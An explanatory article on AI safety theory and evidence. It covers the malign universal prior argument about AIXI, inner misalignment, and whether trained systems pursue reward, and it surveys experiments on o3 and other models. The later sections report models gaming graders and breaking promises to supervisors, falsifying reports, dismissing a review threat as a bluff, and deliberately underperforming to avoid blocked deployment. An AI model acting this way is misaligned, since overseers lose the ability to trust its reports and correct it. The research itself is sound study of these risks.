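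Some civilizations might do this to gain influence in other universes. They would look for places where someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision. A civilization could simulate the decision maker's world and make its own program print exactly what the decision maker's sensors record. AIXI discards only programs that predict wrongly, so it would keep this one. When the important decision arrived, the civilization would switch to a false prediction, such as a large reward for building a machine that serves the civilization's goals.

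Christiano's argument was about pure prediction. AIXI's hypotheses also take the agent's actions as input, so the civilization would need a way to receive them. Christiano said he had thought less about that case but would be surprised if it changed the conclusion.

### Comparing description lengths

The civilization's program matters only if it is not much longer than the honest one. An honest program could simulate the real world and print what AIXI's camera records. It would have to specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and a pointer, meaning instructions for finding the camera in the simulated universe.

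In a comment quoted in Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), the computer engineer Wei Dai compared this program with one that simulates a second universe, where a civilization runs a copy of the real world. For simplicity, he gave both universes the same laws. If K is the length of the shortest description, the lengths of the two programs are:

$$\ell_{\text{real}} = K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{real start}) + K(\text{pointer to camera})$$

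$$\ell_{\text{copy}} = K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{other start}) + K(\text{pointer to copy})$$

The laws cancel when the program lengths are compared. The starting conditions roughly cancel too if civilizations often run such simulations, because the program then needs few extra bits to pick a universe where one does. The simulation technology adds no length, since it develops from the starting conditions under the laws. The comparison therefore depends mainly on the lengths of the pointers.

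The table gives an example in bits, using invented numbers. In this example, one suitable civilization in a million decides to interfere, which takes 20 bits to specify, and that civilization picks its target at random from a billion important observers, which takes 30 bits.

| Part of the program | Real world | Simulated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Starting conditions | 200 | 200 |
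| A civilization that decides to interfere | 0 | 20 |
| Where to read the output | 300 | 60 |
| Which observer the civilization copies | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,310 |

The second program is 190 bits shorter, so AIXI assigns it 2<sup>190</sup> times the probability. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a civilization can control some output much easier to describe than the location of an ordinary camera. If describing that output took 250 bits instead of 60, the two programs would be equally probable.

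Christiano defends this assumption by pointing out that the camera's builders weren't trying to make it easy for a program to find. A civilization that wanted a program to find its message could write it in the highest-energy events in its universe or in star-sized clumps of matter, or repeat it in a vast number of places.

The civilization also saves bits by ignoring observers it doesn't care about. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favors the civilization's own universe, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Concentrating on the important decisions in those universes saves about 30 to 40 bits.

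### Whether a civilization could control the output

Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) disputes the assumption about outputs. A program's output is separate from the universe it simulates, so its inhabitants cannot see what the program prints. For every program that prints 1 when a cell is on, an equally short one prints 0 instead. Cohen concludes that the inhabitants could not deliberately send a message, because they would not know which changes to their world would produce it.

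Christiano replied in the discussion that the inhabitants only have to guess how their universe will be read. The prior includes programs for every way of reading it, and the programs that read it as the inhabitants guessed will match AIXI's data. Not knowing which output will be read as 0 and which as 1 halves their chance of success, but it also halves the weight of the honest program, which has to assign 0 and 1 correctly when it reads the camera.

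Cohen then proposed a different honest competitor. A program could search all possible worlds for data that someone will use in an important decision, and print that data, instead of simulating one world and finding one camera. It would have the civilization's advantage without containing anyone who wanted to deceive. Both programs would need the same number of extra bits to single out AIXI's camera, so those bits cancel.

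He estimated the remaining length of the hostile program at 96 bits: 18 for a civilization to emerge, 18 for the program to have printed nothing before then, 40 for good guesses about the output, 15 for a decision to copy important data and 5 for a decision to deceive. He estimated 30 bits for the honest search, which makes the honest program 2<sup>66</sup> times as probable.

Christiano answered that a program could just as well search all possible worlds for signals that civilizations had left for it to find, and he expected such signals to be easier to describe than "important data". Cohen tentatively estimated that the two searches would differ by only 8 to 15 bits. The calculation does not settle who is right, because nobody has written either program and Cohen's estimate for the guesses about the output alone ranged from 18 to 150 bits.

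Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about motives. Cohen expected that most civilizations that thought about their program's output would believe someone was running the program, and would fear that a wrong prediction would end their world. Christiano replied that nobody has to run it, because a decision maker might simply reason about what the universal prior contains. But then the civilization's choice affects the decision maker only if the decision maker can correctly work out what the civilization would do. Christiano thought this might be the main point of disagreement for many people, and that the argument fails if no civilization sees a reason to act.

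### Penalties, rivals, evidence and running time

A common objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then deceives must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program specifies only a universe and an output, and the deception follows from what that universe's inhabitants decide to do, so it doesn't need a separate instruction. Cyan's reply about the crushed camera had the same form.

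Civilizations with different goals might also cancel out each other's influence on AIXI. Xu thinks one civilization might dominate, because a universe that takes 20 fewer bits to describe has about a million times the weight in the prior. If 100 civilizations had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1%, which would give each full influence over AIXI one time in 100.

A civilization loses little influence over the prediction by acting only rarely. If its program is 1,000 times as probable as the honest one, it controls 99.9% of the prediction, and halving its chance of acting still leaves it with 99.8%. Wyeth doubts that civilizations in separate universes could coordinate so easily, since each would have to predict the others without being able to compute the universal prior.

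The simulation hypotheses lose weight each time the simulators could have interfered and did not, but they may lose it slowly. Suppose the simulators would interfere once, at one of 1,000 equally likely moments. After 500 uneventful moments, AIXI has discarded half the weight of these hypotheses, which reduces the 190-bit lead in the table by 1 bit. The danger in this example is also limited, because even an AIXI certain that it was in such a simulation would initially assign only a 0.1% probability to interference at the next moment. The simulators have much more influence if AIXI can tell which few moments they care about.

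Wyeth argues that these moments would become rarer, because the simulators would choose moments that are easy to describe, and there are only a limited number of those. AIXI would eventually learn that it was not in this kind of simulation, though the possibility of interference might affect its behavior for many years first. Wei Dai replies that the simulators could keep starting new copies from the latest point in real history, so the copies' total weight would not fall.

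Solomonoff's limit on total prediction error offers little protection either, because it allows a few errors at the worst possible moments.

The universal prior sets no limit on running time, which helps the hostile programs because they have to simulate the evolution of a civilization before they can predict anything. A speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs, would reduce this advantage. Xu cautions that some universes might produce civilizations quickly, and that even a fast program could contain a slower one with its own goals.

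The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that the universal prior is uncomputable, so no civilization inside a program can simulate someone using it exactly. The civilization could simulate someone using a practical approximation, but such a method would favor fast programs and give little weight to a program that simulates a whole universe, so the civilization would have little influence over the result.

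A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require an exact simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what would make the government trust him without building a second government to test the guess. Approximate knowledge can sometimes be enough, but the civilization must match a long record of AIXI's percepts without a single error, which is much harder than winning a government's trust.

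### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth originally thought that the simulators' program would also have to specify which planet AIXI was on, so adding simulators could only make the program longer. He also thought that if the universal prior gave simulators substantial weight, people should too, so the simulators would not be exploiting a mistake. Conversations at a 2025 conference, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, persuaded him that the prior is in fact mistaken.

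The mistake comes from AIXI's dualism. People know that anything predicting the universe must be in a part of it where a predictor can exist. The universal prior lacks this knowledge, so it counts the inside of a star or a cloud of dust as a possible source of AIXI's observations. A program that correctly models AIXI's world therefore needs bits to pick out a robot on an inhabited planet. The simulators' program can leave out most of these bits, because simulators would copy only worlds with decision makers in them.

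If it takes 100 bits to distinguish places with decision makers from all the others, the prior lowers the probability that its data comes from a robot by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, and the simulation hypothesis avoids this penalty. Wyeth compares this to a dualist's argument that a thinking being is so unlikely to exist by chance that another thinking being must have created it.

He now finds the argument plausible but still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice. For the prior to be malign, the simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time could be long. The simulators must care a great deal about other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. AIXI's own universe must be computable, and AIXI must be able to work out what the simulators want.

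Wyeth also regards the argument as an unnecessarily complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration. Simulators could have the same effect as Leike and Hutter's bad priors by threatening AIXI with a penalty. Suppose AIXI can earn 0.5 on each remaining step by doing what it thinks the simulators want. If it disobeys, it earns 0.6 per step, or nothing if they carry out the threat. It obeys if it gives the threat a probability above 1/6, and as long as it obeys, it never finds out whether the threat was real. A false promise is easier to expose, because AIXI does what the simulators want and sees that the reward does not arrive.

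### The origin of inner misalignment

The hostile programs resemble the problem of inner misalignment in neural networks, in which a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its training signal rewarded. AIXI selects programs for accurate prediction, and a civilization inside one of them may predict accurately only because doing so serves its own goals.

Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017) gives the example of an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The agent simulates an alien civilization and asks it for a design instead of studying rockets itself. The aliens might supply a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots that serve the aliens' goals.

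Cohen wrote in a comment under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that inner misalignment was "first conceptualized in the AIXI framework", though he doubts that it is likely in highly advanced agents. The early texts only partly support his claim about its origin. Five years before his post on the universal prior, Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that a simulated agent might realize that others were trying to learn from its behavior, and might shape the result to manipulate them.

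Universal induction supplied an early and unusually precise case of inner misalignment, but the more general idea is older and came from evolution. In a message from December 2003, reprinted in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, Wei Dai asked why humans are not faithful servants of their genes, and what this might teach people who hope to build a friendly higher intelligence. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Optimization daemons* also uses natural selection as its classic example, since selection for reproduction produced human brains, which then pursued goals of their own. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the article to about 2016 and lists Wei Dai's message as a forerunner.

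AIXI's version of the problem also differs from the one in neural networks. Wyeth suggests that a malign hypothesis could give AIXI a lasting false belief about where its reward comes from. AIXI might then behave as if it had the wrong goal while still trying to maximize reward.

### What a trained network would need

No neural network runs every possible program, so the argument could apply to one only if the attack does not require this. In a review published with Xu's article, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy argues that the attack does not depend on the universal prior. In her view, it requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the system's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to estimate which civilizations exist in simple universes and what they want. A network with all three could conclude that it was probably in a simulation and try to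 please the simulators, without simulating them in detail.

One reader doubted that a humanlike mind would act on such an argument, because concrete motives usually outweigh abstract speculation. Kosoy replied that people sometimes do drastic things because they believe a god will reward or punish them. Her three conditions also suggest that one remedy is to build systems that reason as part of the world. If a network had learned from human writing that predictors run on computers, it would have less reason to find its own position surprising.

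Training could also produce a hostile part inside the network itself, with no distant civilization involved. Arbital's article implies that this requires training strong enough to create such a part and a network flexible enough to contain one. The part must also improve performance. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post argued that a perfectly efficient predictor would not contain such a part, because no part could predict better than the whole system already did.

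*Open question*, a post about the smallest circuit that can perform a given task, explains how efficiency might help exclude hostile parts. If a hostile part reasons at length about whether to predict well and always decides to, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well. The post leaves open whether the smallest circuit is always free of hostile parts. Even a proof that it is would not cover ordinary neural networks, since training does not search for the smallest circuit.

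## Whether trained systems pursue reward

A broader objection is that training may not produce a reward maximizer at all. A hostile part inside a network is one way this could happen. AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but developers use reward only to adjust a neural network during training. The trained network may pursue reward, pursue something that accompanied reward during training, or have no particular goal.

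Alexander Turner, who also proved a theorem about how many reward functions favor power, argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target". If he is right, the fact that a system was trained with reward is not enough to conclude that it would seize its reward signal.

### What an update does

Developers often train agents with policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO. The network has adjustable parameters, θ, and gives each action a a probability π<sub>θ</sub>(a | h) after the history h. In the simplest version, the network picks an action, a reward R follows, and the training program changes the parameters:

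$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

The last factor, the gradient, is the direction of change that raises the probability of the chosen action fastest, and α is a small step size. Suppose the network has one parameter, θ, currently 0, and chooses action A with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. The gradient for A is then 0.5. If the network chooses A, a reward of 0 leaves θ unchanged, while a reward of 1 with a step size of 0.4 moves θ to 0.2 and the probability of A to about 0.55.

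AIXI's formula uses predicted rewards to compare possible futures. In the update rule, the reward R is a multiplier that the training program applies after the network has acted. The network doesn't have to receive R as an input, predict it or have any concept of it.

Suppose a warehouse robot in training gets a reward of 1 whenever it puts a parcel on the right shelf. Each training update strengthens whatever computations led to that action. The robot might be trying to get parcels onto shelves, following a habit of moving toward matching labels, or trying to get reward. All three lead to the same action, so the reward alone does not favor one over another. If the network has no concept of reward, it has no aim of getting reward, and the update cannot strengthen one.

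The update also works only on actions that the network has tried. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance per episode of stumbling on a way to set its own reward, it has only about a 1% chance of doing so in 10,000 episodes. AIXI can infer from other evidence that tampering would work, and so can tamper at the first opportunity without having tried it before.

Even a robot that understood its training might not tamper with its reward signal. Setting its own reward would strengthen its tendency to tamper and might weaken its interest in parcels. If it cares about parcels now, it has the same reason not to tamper as the chess-playing agent, which used its current utility function to judge a change to that function.

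Turner has since defended the distinction. Commenting as TurnTrout, he objected to an analogy between an AI in training and people who already want money, arguing that an AI does not start out wanting reward and that reward only updates it. He also distinguishes wanting reward from reward hacking. A system that cheats on a programming task may be trying to pass the tests without caring about the reward that the training program computes afterward.

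The original argument assumed that a network has no concept of reward when reward-based training begins, but a language model has by then been trained on text about reward and reinforcement learning. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early, and updates can strengthen them. Turner has accepted this and now considers reward seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doubts that ordinary training would make it a system's main aim.

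### Networks that learn to seek reward

Gwern replied that a training method with no concept of reward seeking can still produce a network that seeks reward. In the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he gives the example of a machine with two arms, one of which yields a reward of 1 and the other 0.

The first network receives no input. Training teaches it to choose the left arm, which gives reward. If someone then stops the training and swaps the arms, the network keeps choosing left and gets no reward. The second network receives a record of its past rewards, and the same method trains it while the arms swap from time to time. When the arms swap after training, it chooses the wrong arm perhaps five times and then switches, even though its parameters are frozen. Training has built a second learning procedure inside the network, and this procedure responds to reward.

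Turner's description fits the first network but not the second. Gwern concludes that nobody can infer what a trained network pursues from the type of algorithm that trained it, and he thinks Turner and the researcher Nora Belrose rely on that inference for some of their conclusions. But in this example the whole task is to pick the arm that gives reward, so the second network never has to choose between doing its task and getting reward without doing it. Its behavior therefore does not show whether it would tamper with its reward.

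Some systems search for reward while they run. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves and favors those with the best estimated results. Such systems pursue a score by construction, as AIXI does, at least among the options the search considers. AlphaZero's search covers only moves in a game, so it would not find a plan to tamper with the score.

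A participant in the discussion who had studied reward in the human brain expected more capable agents to pursue reward more strictly, because they would choose plans by predicted reward and predict it well. People do not fit this view easily, since they sacrifice themselves for others and usually say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfectly enjoyable life. The participant attributed this to people estimating future reward badly. Another commenter doubted that clearer thinking had much effect, because many very rational people choose the things they care about over reward. Turner's account explains the same behavior more simply, since a lifetime of reward could leave people caring about their families instead of the reward.

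### Whether the pursuit of reward generalizes

In the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth replies with an argument that owes much to conversations with Cohen. He argues that a competent system has trained on a very wide range of tasks, through several changes in the kind of training, and that getting reward is the only aim that worked throughout, since an aim that suits only one task fails on the others. People worry about neural networks because they generalize well, and Wyeth argues that one that generalizes well enough should come to behave somewhat like AIXI.

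Training on varied tasks counts against narrow aims, since a robot that aims only to put parcels on shelves will not learn to write software. But the aim of following instructions covers every task, as the aim of getting reward does. Training favors pursuing reward over following instructions only when the two lead to different actions.

Suppose, as a toy model, that each rewarded episode makes a tendency 1% stronger, and that in 1 episode out of 100 the grader mistakenly rewards something other than what the instructions asked for. Over 100,000 episodes, a tendency to do whatever the grader rewards collects 1,000 more rewards than a tendency to follow instructions, so its relative strength grows by a factor of about 21,000. If the grader made only one mistake in the whole run, the advantage would be 1%. Real updates are far messier, but the example suggests that careless grading makes Wyeth's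 conclusion more likely.

The tendency to please the grader wins in this model, but that is still different from seizing the reward signal. If developers protect the signal so well that tampering never succeeds in training, no update reinforces it. The system could have learned to care about either the grader's approval or the recorded number, and its training data would fit both, just as data from a working camera fit both of Cohen's models of reward. AIXI would run a test to find out which one determines its reward, but a trained system would do so only if it already cared about the answer.

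Wyeth also argues that a network's goals should be about as stable as its abilities. He compares a system whose goal changes with the date to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented color, which applies to green things observed before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. He asks why a change of date would disrupt a system's goal but not its abilities.

One answer is that experience corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. A robot that is wrong about where a wall is will hit it, but it can have the wrong goal without making any false predictions. A goal can also go wrong without changing. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that small networks trained to reach one kind of object in a maze had consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, tending to head for those that shared features with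 their old goals, especially shape. These networks had trained on only one or two goals, so the result does not refute an argument about systems trained on thousands of tasks, but it does show competent behavior continuing without the intended goal.

### Reward during deployment

Turner's distinction is clearest for a system whose training has ended. Its parameters are fixed and it receives no rewards, so it is unclear what pursuing reward would mean. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes its later behavior. Both notions apply to an agent that keeps learning, but only the first applies after training ends.

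Wyeth expects developers to build systems of the second kind. Developers want systems to work on tasks for weeks and learn along the way. He thinks these systems will probably receive many reward-based updates during a task instead of one large update at the end. A competent system could probably tell from the updates how well it was doing. Developers might also show it the rewards directly, which would help them steer it. Such a system would receive a stream of rewards much as AIXI does.

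Receiving rewards for longer does not make a system want them, as Wyeth recognizes when he asks whether the systems will "listen". People also learn from reward all their lives. But continual learning removes the objection that reward has no meaning after training, and it would give a system like Gwern's second network the record of rewards that its inner procedure needs.

In July 2026, Wyeth announced AIXI Labs, a London non-profit that he directs, with Hutter as research director. Its founders believe that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue long-term goals while they keep learning converge toward some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They say this claim needs to be made more rigorous.

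A commenter on the announcement by AIXI Labs accepted that a theorist could define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI, but saw little reason to expect real systems to follow it. In practice, people use reward to communicate the behavior they want. In AIXI's formula, reward is the whole goal, so an agent that approaches AIXI gets better at a problem that developers are not trying to solve. The commenter thinks that developers settled on pretraining followed by short training episodes with a fairly secure reward partly because this combination communicates what they want, and that they would hesitate to adopt a method that lost this advantage.

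The commenter also questioned Cohen's argument that an agent would stop treating reward as evidence of what people want once it understood that its hardware delivers the reward. People know that everything they learn about others comes through their eyes and ears, and they still learn what others want.

The pressure on developers is real, but it corrects only the failures they notice. A reward seeker that hid its aim until it could take control would give them no reason to change their methods. The comparison with human senses is more persuasive because it shows that an intelligent learner can care about something beyond its inputs. It doesn't explain how to train such a learner, however.

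### How a system might stop pursuing reward

Wyeth describes three ways in which a trained system might turn out not to pursue reward as it became superintelligent:

1. **Deployment differs from training.** Rewards may no longer change the system in the way they used to. Whatever it pursued during training might then stop making sense, with unpredictable results.
2. **The system reconsiders its goal.** It might realize that it is part of the physical world and that reward is just another physical event, and stop caring about it. It could go on earning reward to avoid being changed, and act against people at the first promising chance.
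3. **The system never wanted reward.** It might have learned a substitute so good that its behavior looks like reward seeking through several deployments. A new year, a new president or a very strange prompt could then separate the two.

Wyeth takes the second and especially the third less seriously than he did before his discussions with Cohen, but he is not confident in this judgment and does not think developers should act as if there were no problem. He suspects that his remaining confusion about the first two is related to embedded agency, since AIXI cannot discover that it is a physical object and so cannot show how that discovery might affect a system's goal.

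The generalization argument is weakest against the second possibility, that a system earns reward only to protect another goal. Such a system takes the same actions in training as one that pursues reward for its own sake. Training on more tasks would not distinguish the two as long as both earned every available reward.

### Why another goal may be no safer

If trained systems do not want reward, the argument that they would seize the reward signal for its own sake fails, but other arguments for danger still apply. A robot whose only aim was to shelve as many parcels as possible over the next century would have reasons to avoid shutdown and acquire resources. It might also want control of its reward signal, because people could use the signal to change its aim through training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists two ways an agent can become misaligned: developers may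 reward the wrong thing, or the system may learn a different goal from the one they rewarded.

Wyeth says a trained system is dangerous by default whether it seeks reward or ends up wanting something else. He associates the older fear, of reward seeking, with Bostrom, and the fear that the system will want something else with Yudkowsky and Soares.

A system with an unknown goal would in some respects be harder to manage than one that seeks reward. People who control a reward seeker's signal can influence its behavior, and they know what it would want if it escaped their control. If they did not know a system's goal, they could not bargain with it, and a safety plan that relied on its wanting reward might fail without warning. Wyeth acknowledges that safety research based on AIXI concentrates on the problems that remain after a system has reliably acquired reward as its goal.

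Some other goals would be much safer, though. A robot that has only learned a habit of moving toward matching labels has no reason to make long-term plans. A system could also learn roughly what its developers intended, or have no stable aim at all. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) distinguishes systems that fail by pursuing the wrong goal from systems that fail by taking actions that serve no goal. Turner's objection therefore replaces the definite prediction that trained systems will pursue reward with a range of possible outcomes, and anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that the dangerous ones are likely.

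### Prediction and planning

AIXI combines a predictor with a planner, and trained systems resemble the predictor more closely.

Pretraining adjusts a language model to give a higher probability to the next piece of real text. A standard measure counts a predictor's error as one bit if it gave the correct answer a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. A version of Solomonoff's limit on the universal prior's errors applies to this measure. A language model has no such guarantee, but training adjusts it to reduce its error on the same measure. It also updates its predictions as it processes a text, without changing its parameters.

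Wyeth considers pretrained networks close to the black-box predictor in AIXI's definition, because people can read the networks' probabilities but understand little about how the networks compute them. In the discussion of the lab's announcement, a member of AIXI Labs went further and called language models the best known approximation of AIXI. For pretrained networks, this comparison covers only the prediction half of AIXI, because a model that only predicts text has no reward to maximize. Cohen and Hutter do not expect imitators, which also lack a reward to maximize, to cause extinction.

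The planner is harder to find in a trained network than in AIXI. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes AIXI's capabilities as entirely separate from its goal, so a designer could replace the goal and keep everything else. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's parameters together, without setting some aside for a goal. Wyeth concedes that the resulting policy does not expose any explicit planning, and that AIXI may therefore lead researchers to overestimate how much of a system they can inspect. He mentions that critics often prefer shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope. It describes a trained system as a collection of drives that different situations activate.

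### A universal agent without a world model

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an agent called AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). AIQI predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, without ever simulating its environment or planning ahead. This weakens a further argument a critic might make, that AIXI cannot be a guide to trained policies because it plans through a model of its environment and they do not.

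AIQI predicts its return, a total in which later rewards count for less. It counts only the first H rewards after an action and rounds the total down to one of M levels. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the rewards 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625. With ten levels, AIQI rounds this down to 0.6.

AIQI inserts past returns into its history and uses Bayes' rule to weight many hypotheses about what return comes next. It cannot insert the return for its latest action, because the rewards have not arrived yet. It therefore inserts returns only at intervals of at least H steps, so that each one is already available. With a small probability, it acts at random instead of using its predictions.

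| | What it predicts | How it chooses | Role of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts, including rewards | Searches possible futures | Ranks futures |
| Pretrained language model | Text | Samples from its predictions | None |
| Policy-gradient network | Nothing in particular | Samples from learned probabilities | Scales updates |
| AIQI | Its own return | Usually takes the action with the highest predicted return | Ranks actions |

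Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's settings can be chosen so that its expected return eventually stays within any desired margin ε of the best possible:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\left(V^{*}_t - V^{\text{AIQI}}_t\right) \le \varepsilon$$

Here V<sup>*</sup> is the highest expected return available from AIQI's current history. The theorem requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the correct prediction of its own returns. A reflective oracle can supply this "grain of truth". Neither AIXI nor any other agent that never acts at random meets the same standard when ε is below 1/4. Kim and Lee also used their technique to prove a similar result for Self-AIXI without the assumption about untried actions that Wyeth had criticized.

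The theorem does not guarantee that AIQI is safe or even careful. If AIQI has ten possible actions and acts at random 1% of the time, it takes any particular action by chance about once in 1,000 steps. If one of those actions is always fatal, AIQI has at least a 63% chance of taking it within 1,000 steps. It would still satisfy the theorem, because no policy can earn any reward after that.

AIQI shows that an agent can approach optimal behavior in a very broad class of environments without a built-in planner. Its hypotheses can include programs that simulate the world to predict an action's return, so it may come to use a model that nobody designed into it. The lack of a visible planner in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network will not behave like AIXI. But AIQI ranks its actions by predicted reward because Kim and Lee defined it that way, whereas a policy-gradient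 network would have to learn to pursue reward during training.

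## What experiments on trained models show about reward seeking

Researchers have begun to test whether trained systems pursue reward. They look for cases in which the grader, the program or model that scores a system's output, rewards something other than what the developers intended. In all other cases, a system that does what the grader rewards acts the same as one that does what its developers intend, so researchers cannot distinguish the two by their good scores in ordinary training.

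Reward hacking is common enough to distort measurements of ability. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimates the length of the longest tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

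A system that cheats may be pursuing reward, repeating a habit that earned reward in training, or acting the way its training text led it to expect an AI to act. These explanations predict different behavior when circumstances change.

| Change | Pursuit of reward | Learned habit | Imitation of text about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the grader now rewards something else | Behavior follows the grader | Little change | Little change |
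| A cheat visibly stops earning reward | Cheating stops | Cheating continues | Little change |
| The model reads different text about AI before the same training | Little change | Little change | Behavior changes |

Most of these experiments test whether a model tries to satisfy its grader, not whether it would take control of the grader as AIXI would.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

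Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wanted to change a model's beliefs about the grader without mentioning the grader in the test, because a capable model might recognize the hint and guess what the testers hoped to see. They therefore trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents that presented a claim about what the grader rewarded as fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on that claim, so the model had no behavior to copy.

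A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it because the grader likes it or because it assumes that users do too. To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader preferred a style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The difference in behavior between the copies measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

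The researchers checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, although the user-pleasing model seemed to side slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model from a stage of reinforcement learning before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's style preferences more than earlier ones did. When the documents instead put users and OpenAI's leadership in conflict, the model's behavior changed much less over training.

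In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
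|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time, which suggests it already assumed the grader wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

These results fit the pursuit of a grader's approval much better than a fixed habit, because the same checkpoint behaved very differently when it had different beliefs about the grader. Imitation does not easily explain the growth across checkpoints, since they came from one training run and had the same pretraining. However, the evidence comes from only that run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the extra training may have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

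Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents mentioned none of the cheats, so learning to cheat had made both models more responsive to graders in general.

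None of this shows whether such a model would take control of its reward signal. A further version of the experiment could separate the grader's approval from the recorded score. The documents might describe a grader that disapproves of altered scores and a training program that uses them anyway. In a simulated test, a model that wanted approval would leave the score alone, while one that wanted reward as AIXI does would change it.

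### Models that reason about their graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examines this reasoning during the same stage of o3's training. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that the task does not mention. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tests. Metagaming also increased in tests of ability, and in some tasks it increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length overall.

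Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no signs that o3 was playing the evil AI of fiction when they used tests that had revealed such a character in other models. This is evidence against one form of the imitation explanation, although a model could also imitate less dramatic text about AI.

A follow-up post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, describes a simpler test. The instructions ask for one kind of number, odd or even, while a field labelled "reward" indicates that the other kind scores. The late o3 checkpoint followed the field more often than the early one. It did not follow the field when the label was a word like "cost" or "loss", though a model that obeyed any conspicuous hint would have followed the field whatever its name. It even decoded and followed a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language.

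The late checkpoint sometimes followed the field even when told in its instructions that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning. In some of these runs, it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

A commenter on the post argued that a model hiding some other goal would not have taken such obvious bait, so this one probably wanted reward for its own sake. The post's author replied that a model might correctly expect no serious retraining for such a small offense, and that nobody can yet tell whether this model seeks reward for its own sake or to protect another goal. Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish the two either. One possible test is to make a model believe that certain scores are recorded but never used to change it. A model that valued the score itself would still pursue it, while one that earned reward only to protect another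 goal would no longer have a reason to. The result might be hard to interpret, because o3 tends to reason at length about what its testers want it to think.

Later training gave mixed results. In the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing down its reasoning. In a test where the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

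Researchers can also look for unwritten reasoning in a network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues summarize Anthropic's findings on its own models. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. Some of that reward had therefore depended on the model representing the grader, even though policy-gradient training does not require a model to do so.

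### Models that control or investigate their scores

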